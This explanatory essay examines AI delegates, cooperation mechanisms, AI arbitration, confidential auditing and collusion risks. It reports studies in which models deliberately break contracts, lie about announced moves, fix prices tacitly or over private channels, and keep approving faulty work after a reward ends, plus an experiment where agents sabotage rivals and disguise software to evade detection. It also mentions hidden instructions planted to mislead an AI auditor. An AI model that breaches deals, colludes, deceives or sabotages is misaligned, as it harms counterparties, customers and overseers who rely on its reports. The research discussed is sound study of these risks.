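AI delegates often break agreements that nobody enforces. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate 162 supply contracts, and the models reached agreement on 159. In a separate test, the models were given ready-made contracts to carry out over 11 simulated weeks, with no enforcement. The other party was a program that complied until the model broke the contract. As suppliers, the models broke the contract in 16% to 42% of games.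 As a customer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke it in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after everything had arrived.

Random price changes and spoilage caused some of the suppliers' failures, but a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning suggests that 94% of the customers' breaches were deliberate. Breaches were also about as common when the contracts were easy to keep. GPT-5.6 Sol gained little from breaching contracts, averaging 366 points, compared with 344 for a program that kept them.

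Sajja and colleagues originally told the models only to earn as much as possible. Breach rates fell to between 3% and 13% when the models were told not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again. A principal could add such a sentence to a delegate's instructions, but the other side usually can't see those instructions, so it needs some other reason to rely on the deal.

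### Changing the rules of the game

One approach is to change the rules so that selfish agents do better by cooperating. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde, Cooperative AI Foundation, September 2026) compares four ways of doing this. In its experiments, six language models, including two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, made more than 50,000 decisions across five games.

The Prisoner's Dilemma was one of the games. Each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse, or "defect". A player who defects while the other cooperates earns 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, explain how each change to the rules works:

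- **Repeated play.** After each round, there is an 80% chance of another with the same partner. Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect for good. Cooperating earns 2 points a round for five rounds on average, or 10 in total. Defecting at once earns 3 points and then 1 in each of the four remaining rounds, or 7. Cooperation stops paying if the chance of another round falls below one half.
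- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see how each new partner has behaved.
- **Mediation.** Here this means handing one's move to a third party, unlike the AI mediators of earlier sections. The third party might promise to cooperate for both players if both hand over their moves, and to defect for anyone who does so alone. Nobody can then exploit a player who hands over a move.
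- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a defector has to pay the other player 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

The models wrote the contracts and the third party's plans themselves, then voted on which to use. The table gives average scores for four of the five games, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means full cooperation.

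| Rule | Average score | Score after less successful models drop out |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with the partner's record and those of past partners | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with the partner's record only | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Repeated play | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four approaches can sustain full cooperation among rational players. But everyone defecting remains an equilibrium, much as everyone refusing to sign does in a plain assurance contract. The scores therefore depend on whether the models reach the cooperative equilibrium. The results varied a good deal between games, so it is uncertain whether mediation or repeated play works better.

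Reputation did worst, perhaps because a record of past moves is hard to interpret. A player may have defected to punish a cheat or to exploit someone honest. The models did slightly worse with the fuller records, which should have helped them tell the two motives apart. Tewolde suggests that the models also needed a shared idea of what counts as good behaviour, and stresses that the experiment compared only particular versions of each approach.

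The last column is calculated by assuming that users keep switching to the models that earn most. Without any mechanism, this switching eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With a mechanism, it mainly reduced the share of models that handled the rules badly, and cooperation became almost complete. This is encouraging, but the calculation only changed the shares of the same six models and didn't include agents built to exploit the rules.

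### Who makes the agents pay?

Contracts had an important advantage in these games because the software moved the points, so nobody could refuse to pay. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* gives a better idea of how much that matters. Two AI players cross a board of coloured squares, and each often needs the other to pay for some of its moves. When they could only promise to pay, they failed to do so 32% of the time. The rate ranged from 1% to 94% depending on the model, and some of the players who didn't pay had run out of chips.

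A contract carried out automatically by software raised the players' combined reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's reward rose by 68%, while the stronger player's hardly changed.

Contracts in ordinary language were less successful, even though an AI judge enforced them. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached their goals 79% of the time with the software contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with the ordinary-language one. The judge read the agreements accurately. Players seem to have done worse because they relied too heavily on a contract that didn't cover everything they needed, and turned down further trades.

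Delegates from different companies may disagree about what a promise is. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models announce their moves before making them. Some models treated the announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting gaps in earnings lasted all ten rounds. When models broke their word, they had usually planned to do so before making the announcement.

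Repeated play can make agreements hold without an enforcer, but it stops working when one deal matters more than all the later ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. The village will buy land for only one dike, so the miller can't rely on the prospect of future deals to make it keep its word.

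### Can agents cooperate because they are alike?

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar their partner was to them, a method that needs neither enforcement nor a second round. If two agents nearly always make the same choice, an agent that defects should expect its partner to defect too.

Suppose a player who is about to cooperate considers defecting, and believes there is a probability b that the partner would switch too. Defecting then earns 1 with probability b and 3 otherwise, or 3 − 2b on average. Cooperating earns 2, so it is at least as good as defecting when b is one half or more. Philosophers dispute this reasoning because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

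Six of the nine models never cooperated at 0% similarity and began always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated when the researchers said a high score came from coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how a partner will behave. A cheat could exploit such models by inventing a score.

The method also depended heavily on how the researchers measured similarity. The models achieved just over 70% of the possible gain from cooperation when real similarity scores were calculated from their answers to moral or personality questions, but less than 2% when the scores came from a hard exam on which their answers differed widely.

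### AI arbitration

Outside a game, somebody has to decide whether a party has broken the contract. In arbitration, the parties appoint a private judge, and the courts will normally enforce the judge's decision. Arbitration costs too much for most small disputes. Forethought's sketches of coordination technologies include a cheap version in which an AI is the arbitrator.

Suppose the village also promised the miller a sound weir by spring. When the two sides signed, an AI system would explain how it understood each term and ask them to confirm it. It might ask how much a "sound" weir may leak. If they later had a dispute, it would collect their records, question each side privately and write a decision with reasons. Money that the village had put in escrow would then go to the miller or back to the village. Either side could pay a small fee for a more thorough automated review or a larger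 one for a human review, or go to court as a last resort.

Escrow would put most of these decisions into effect without a court, though it can't force anyone to mend the weir. The facts may be harder to establish than the terms. In the study by Sajja and colleagues, a language model translated all the final agreements correctly into formal terms, according to a manual check. But a system that receives only documents can't inspect a weir, and may have to choose between the miller's photographs and the village's.

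AI arbitration already exists in a limited form. AAA-ICDR (2025), the American Arbitration Association and its international division, announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, developers trained it on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 cases. The AI summarises each side's case, the parties correct the summary, and the AI drafts an award. A human arbitrator then revises and issues it.

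AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator at first handled construction claims of up to $25,000, with disputes between insurers and healthcare providers planned next, according to National Law Review. It has since expanded to commercial cases, but Quinn Emanuel's *What Is the AI Arbitrator?* (2026) notes that it had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator* advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. Faegre Drinker traces similar figures to early testing, so they are weak evidence of what real users will save.

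There is even less evidence about accuracy. AAA-ICDR's announcement gives no error rate and no figure for how often human arbitrators change the drafts. A useful trial would run the system alongside ordinary arbitration and compare the outcomes. It could also submit the same file several times, varying the wording or order of the evidence, to see whether the decision changes. No trial of this kind appears to have been published.

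### Will courts enforce an AI's decision?

In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on legal authorities invented by an AI tool. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind. The arbitrator had dismissed a claim for about C$1.2 million because it came after a 90-day deadline, and every authority he cited was fictitious. He said he had written the award himself and then asked the tool to add authorities, which he didn't check. The court concluded that he had handed over his power to decide, and ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator.

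The court didn't forbid arbitrators to use AI. It accepted that an award could stand despite minor AI use or a few wrong references, but in this case the invented sources were the whole legal basis of the decision. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the Quebec rule closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts enforce awards from other countries. Courts elsewhere might therefore find the ruling persuasive.

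An award that no human had reviewed would be more vulnerable to challenge. Mayer Brown notes that French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator. In England, a challenger would have to show a serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice, so an award might survive if the result would have been the same without the irregularity. English courts may also refuse to hear a challenge over an opponent's invented citation if the challenger could have spotted it during the case but didn't object.

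The AAA-ICDR's human arbitrator is therefore a legal safeguard as well as a check on quality. But paying a person to read every case limits how cheap the service can become. Awards may cost a third less, which helps a builder with a $20,000 claim but probably not neighbours arguing over 50 coins. For disputes that small, escrow and an agreement in advance to accept the decision may be more practical than a court-enforceable award.

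### Confidential monitoring

An arbitrator can act only if somebody notices a breach. Suppose the village also owes the miller a tenth of the tolls from a road along the dike. He suspects the village is underpaying him, but it doesn't want to show him its accounts. They could hire an AI auditor and agree to ask it only whether the miller has received at least a tenth of the tolls.

The auditor would read the accounts and ask for anything that seemed missing. Both sides would receive the same report, with the answer and a judgement of whether the auditor had seen enough to be confident in it. The operator would then wipe the accounts from the auditor's machine. The miller would learn whether the village had paid him properly, but not who used the road or how much the village earned.

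The village still has to trust whoever runs the auditor. Trusted hardware, like the protected machines some researchers propose for negotiations over inventions, can replace part of that trust. When the machine loads a program, its chip calculates a short fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The village and the miller can compare this fingerprint with that of the program they agreed on. A match is good evidence that a genuine chip loaded the right program, including its instruction to delete the accounts.

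That evidence is reliable only if the manufacturer is honest and nobody has extracted the key or otherwise broken into the chip. Researchers have broken into several designs. Even perfect hardware couldn't prove that the accounts were true or complete, because the village could keep a second set of books and load only the first. The fingerprint also identifies the AI model without showing that its judgement is sound. The village might hide an instruction in the accounts telling the auditor to report that all is well. Hidden instructions like this made some AI delegates breach their duties in Liu's tests.

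Records that the village doesn't control would help. A toll gate could sign each reading with its own secret key, and the auditor could compare the total with bank statements. To cheat, the village would then have to tamper with the gate or send carts around it, which neighbours might notice.

Monitoring also works only if getting caught carries a penalty. If a party gains 100 coins by cheating undetected and loses 300 if caught, cheating is profitable on average until the chance of detection reaches 25%. If cheaters only have to give the money back, even a very good auditor would not deter a party that cared only about money.

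### Agreements between states

States can write penalties into a treaty, but no court can reliably make them pay. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its authority. In 1986, it ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels there. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a United Nations resolution calling on it to comply.

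Treaties depend mostly on repeated play, in which each side keeps to the deal because the other would otherwise stop. This requires each side to see what the other is doing. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched as the two governments destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 provided for no routine inspections, and laboratories are much easier to disguise than missiles. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the convention.

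Confidential monitoring might make some states more willing to accept inspection, since an auditor could answer one question without revealing a site's other secrets. But a state that meant to cheat would withhold the site from inspection. Similarly, AI arbitration might settle whether a breach had occurred, but a state could ignore the decision, and would have reason to distrust an arbitrator built by a rival's companies. Two states could each run their own system on the same evidence and, if the two systems agreed, treat that as stronger grounds for a complaint.

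### Agreements between AI developers

Some parts of AI development are easy for outsiders to observe, while others are easy to hide. Outsiders can find very large data centres from satellite images and their demand for electricity, and anyone with access to a released model can test what it can do. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will admit outside evaluators, who could also see unreleased models and interview staff. A confidential auditor could read a developer's computing logs and report only whether any training run had exceeded an agreed size.

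A developer that wanted to cheat could leave a model off the list it gave the evaluators, rent computers through another company, or split a training run between several sites. It could also pass training off as ordinary use, because some current training methods consist largely of having the model attempt tasks and then adjusting it according to the results. Trusted hardware might eventually record what each registered chip had done, but it couldn't rule out the use of unregistered chips. Better training methods can also make a model more capable without more computing, so a limit on computing would gradually become less effective.

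Courts might also refuse to enforce such an agreement. Two American companies can normally sue each other for breach of contract, but under the competition law that Felstead describes, a judge might find a joint pause illegal. A company that kept its word could then be unable to claim damages, and might face penalties for signing.

An agreement between American and Chinese developers could send disputes to arbitration, since both countries belong to the New York Convention. But the Convention lets courts refuse to enforce awards that conflict with their country's public policy, and either government could order its companies to ignore the deal. Money also wouldn't restore the lead lost by the company that kept the agreement.

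Developers would therefore have to rely mainly on each other's ability to resume work. Frequent reporting would make this safer. If evaluators reported every month and each company could restart as soon as another was caught cheating, the cheater would gain a head start of about a month, compared with as much as a year if reports were yearly.

Even frequent checks may fail if a company believes its next model will give it a lead nobody can overcome, because it would then have little to fear from its rivals' retaliation. Breaking the agreement at that point would be last-mile betrayal on a very large scale. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation stops being worthwhile when the chance of another round falls below one half. An agreement to slow down is therefore probably easiest to sustain while every developer still expects a long race.

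## Could better tools for cooperation do harm?

A cartel is also a group of people who would all gain by cooperating. Suppose four carters sell the village stone for its dike. A load costs them 10 coins, competition keeps the price at 11, and the village needs 1,000 loads. If all four charged 20, together they would earn 9,000 coins more. That is the joint surplus of their agreement, and the village pays all of it. Joint surplus includes only the gains of the parties to a deal, so a tool that increases it can leave everybody else worse off.

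The carters face much the same obstacles as the villagers. A carter who raises his price alone loses his customers. Each can profit by secretly charging 19, and no court will enforce their illegal agreement. Officers planning a coup have an assurance problem, because anyone who moves before enough others have joined will probably go to prison. These obstacles protect the public, and a tool that removes them for neighbours may remove them for cartels and plotters too.

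It isn't always clear whether a group is cooperating at the expense of outsiders. Forethought lists collusion between AI companies against the rest of society among the possible harms, but it also hopes that better coordination would let the same companies choose to be cautious. A joint slowdown could be collusion or caution, depending on how it affects people outside the industry.

### What would each tool give a conspiracy?

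An ordinary crowdfunding campaign is of little use to plotters, because anyone can read it. A contract that hides names until enough people have signed is more useful to them. It would protect an officer who wants to overthrow the government just as it would protect an employee who wants to criticise the boss. Both risk signing a contract that is a trap, and a security service can probably set better traps than an employer can.

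An AI mediator could speed up bargaining inside a cartel. Its members have to agree on a price and on who serves which customers, but none of them wants to reveal their costs to the others. A mediator that heard from each member in confidence could propose terms within minutes, without a meeting that outsiders might notice.

The cartel then has to stop its members from cheating. It can't go to court, so automatic enforcement would help. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of research, summarises an argument that a smart contract could record any sale below the agreed price and punish the seller. The argument is informal, and the contract could punish only the sales it detected. A carter who privately gave a customer cash back would escape punishment. A confidential AI auditor with access to every carter's accounts would make such cheating harder.

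Automatic contracts can also break up a conspiracy. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) describes a customer who pays two cloud-computing companies to do the same calculation and compares their answers. The companies could save money by agreeing on a wrong answer, and could enforce that agreement with a contract of their own. The customer therefore offers a "Traitor's contract", which lets off a company that reports the plot, but only one. The company that reports still submits the agreed wrong answer, so it doesn't break the conspirators' contract and can't be punished under it. Competition authorities use a similar idea when they spare the first cartel member to confess.

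### AI sellers that keep prices high

AI agents can arrive at cartel-like prices without being told to. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four AI sellers set prices for 200 rounds. Lee instructed each one to maximise its long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating. The sellers couldn't communicate, but they could see everyone's prices from the last 20 rounds. Each unit cost them 1.00. Normal competition would lead to a price of 1.33, while a perfect cartel would charge 2.05.

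Lee used the cheapest current model from each of four companies. In each of the 11 markets, the same model ran all four sellers, two models ran two sellers each, or four different models ran one seller each. Lee ran each market 20 times. In the table, 0% means sellers earned the competitive profit and 100% means they earned as much as a perfect cartel would.

| Sellers | Share of the extra cartel profit | Average price |
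|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers earned little because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. They left customers worse off than a cartel would have, but a regulator who looked only at profits might have thought the market was competitive.

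It is debatable whether this behaviour counts as collusion. Human cartels usually hold together because members expect to be punished for undercutting. Lee's Claude and Gemini sellers opened at the same high price in every run, lowered their prices over roughly the first 30 rounds, and then mostly stopped reacting. When a rival undercut them after that, they lowered their own price in the next round only about a fifth of the time. A competitor could exploit this. By Lee's figures, a seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the other three kept theirs unchanged would raise its profit by about 70%. High prices that depend on every seller staying passive may not last once one firm buys better software, but customers pay them until then.

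*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that such prices depend on who is competing. Two agents with long-term goals charged 22% more than the competitive price. That markup fell to 10% when one agent had only short-term goals, and to 7% when one had less data about the market. The markup was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But adding sellers may not reliably prevent high prices, since Lee's four Claude sellers charged over 40% more than the competitive price. The two experiments used different models and rules, which could explain the difference.

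How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where sellers offer identical goods and theory predicts that competition will push the price down almost to cost. Agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every round, but they moved towards the competitive price when they worked from summaries and updated their pricing plan only every 25 rounds. An inspector who checked only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

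AI sellers that can talk to each other may explicitly agree to fix prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes markets of three to eight Claude sellers, each told to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes an auction experiment in which agents fixed prices and took turns at the profitable trades when they could chat. With Grok 4, 75% of games scored high for illegality, compared with 32% with Claude Sonnet 4. Both models are from 2025.

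Telling agents not to collude helps only partly. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), a warning in the instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting the damages a colluding firm could expect to pay brought prices close to that level, and adding a new competitor that priced at random pushed them lower still. Garra calls this evidence preliminary.

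Collusion can also outlast the reward for it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that had to check each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy, with a reward for approving the work anyway. Pairs that had got used to approving it often continued after being told that the reward had ended. Wiping the agents' memory stopped this, and so did fixing the fault that had made proper checking impossible. Delegates that remember earlier dealings could pick up similar habits.

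### Would delegates do the same?

The danger is price-fixing between delegates on the same side. The miller and the village have opposing interests in the price, so their delegates have little reason to fix it together. But if ten landowners had suitable strips, competition among them would normally keep the price down, and the village would lose that protection if their delegates all held out for the same high price. Unlike Lee's sellers, delegates exchange messages as part of their job, and a mediator that serves several sellers could become the kind of private channel that Anthropic's agents used.

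On the other hand, landowners sell a strip once, while the AI sellers had many rounds in which to settle into a pattern. The customers in the experiments by Lee, Keppo and Bichler were formulas that couldn't haggle, look elsewhere or organise a boycott, whereas a buyer with a good delegate could do all three. The results are most worrying where firms sell to the public every day, and are much weaker evidence about single negotiations.

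Evidence from real markets is consistent with this, though it concerns older software. Lee cites Assad and others (2024), who found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The US government's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, was about competitors sharing information, and Keppo and colleagues connect it to their finding about data.

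The law usually requires an agreement before it punishes a cartel, and firms whose software only watches rivals' prices may never have made one. Lee also found that the seller whose software kept the price up earned less than the sellers who priced just below it, so a court looking for the firm that led prices up would find one that had gained relatively little. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, for example, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and DeepSeek made more money.

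### Who controls the mediator?

A corrupt human mediator can spoil only the deals he handles, but a platform might mediate a million sales a year. If it shifted each price by two coins in favour of sellers who paid it a fee, buyers would lose two million coins, and few would notice. People in Project Deal didn't notice larger losses from having a weaker delegate. AI facilitators have also shifted groups' decisions without anyone intending it.

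A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked "Who controls the coordination layer?" and compared the platforms to financial infrastructure, whose owners can shape the market that depends on it. An outsider who broke into a platform or misled its model could have the same influence. A break-in could also expose the negotiating limits that everyone had confided to the mediator.

Another reader worried that if AI systems bargain, arbitrate and monitor for everyone, a system with the wrong goals would be in a powerful position. One of Forethought's authors replied that manipulation by people was the more pressing concern, because many of the tools could run on models not much stronger than those of spring 2026, while effective scheming by an AI would require significantly more capable models. The author also suggested running older, cheaper models alongside the main one and investigating any disagreements.

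The second suggestion is sensible, though models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a piece of work. The first part of the reply looks less secure after another Anthropic experiment, in which three copies of a Claude model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language. Every version tested began to sabotage its rivals, and some agents disguised their software to avoid detection. This shows that models can already deceive one another when their instructions conflict, though it is far from a plan to capture a platform. The results varied widely, and with Mythos 5, one of the newer models, 98% of the runs ended in a truce.

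Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few companies to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He also points out that a group of agents can develop a bias that none of them has individually. In an experiment he took part in, groups of agents that had to agree on a name came to strongly prefer one, though no agent showed that preference alone. Inspecting each delegate before sale would not reveal a bias of this kind. He would divide power between several institutions, as is done in markets, and asks whether a person harmed by such an outcome could reach someone with the authority to correct it.

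### Who gets the tools first?

Firms can earn money by negotiating faster, so they will probably adopt these tools early. Forethought expects governments and very large groups to be slower, because commercial incentives affect them less and some of the tools use a lot of computing power. It also expects diplomacy to lag behind business, although the stakes in diplomacy may be much higher. In the meantime, a company using these tools might bargain with a city whose officials still work without them.

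People without an agent could lose out even when nobody bargains against them. Baronchelli cites research by Laurito and others in which language models choosing between products or academic papers favoured those with AI-written descriptions more than human judges did. If agents come to screen job applications, people who write their own may be at a disadvantage.

Honest tools may also spread more slowly than dishonest ones. A reader of Forethought's post observed that people who bargain for themselves can exaggerate and change their minds, which a delegate built to tell the truth can't do. The reply was that an honest delegate could still keep secrets, and could earn a reputation for honesty that few individuals have enough dealings to build. Building that reputation would take time, and the first users would be at a disadvantage until then.

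### The case for building them anyway

Forethought argues for speeding up "defense-favoured" coordination tools, designed to help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack, rather than every coordination tool. The tools are useful enough that somebody will almost certainly build them, so if careful people stay away, others will decide how they work. Early work could influence which versions appear, how seriously their makers take the risks, and how soon the public gets access. Wide access would help citizens coordinate against cartels and coups. Some uses also look hard to abuse, such as open facilitation of a group's discussion, since a conspiracy needs secrecy.

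This is a strong argument for open facilitation. Forethought acknowledges that small groups with clear interests already find it fairly easy to talk. Four carters can meet in a barn but a thousand villagers can't, so easier discussion should help the public more than it helps a cartel. But the carters' main difficulty is trusting one another afterwards, so secret monitoring and automatic penalties could help them a great deal.

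The argument that the tools will come anyway is weakest for confidential monitoring. Forethought thinks commercial incentives alone may not be enough to develop it, and would like charities and governments to help pay. If those incentives are too weak, the extra money might make the tool arrive much sooner. Funding it could still be right, because agreements between states or AI developers may depend on such monitoring, but the case for funding has to rest on that benefit rather than on the claim that the tool is coming anyway.

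Openness also has limits as a safeguard. Public prices help customers compare sellers, but they also let sellers match one another's prices, as Anthropic's agents did. Nor does wide access to these tools guarantee that many people will use them. If the carters take 9,000 coins from 100 households, each household loses 90 and may leave the work of resisting to its neighbours.

Researchers at Forethought say they are not yet confident which versions are best, and that they have seen no convincing analysis from anyone else. One could start by asking whether large, open groups need each design more than small, secret ones do. For confidential monitoring, a possible compromise is to let a court see which questions the parties have asked the auditor. The miller and the village could accept that, but it would expose a cartel. This safeguard would be hardest to apply between rival states, whose agreements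 most need monitoring, because they have no court that both trust.
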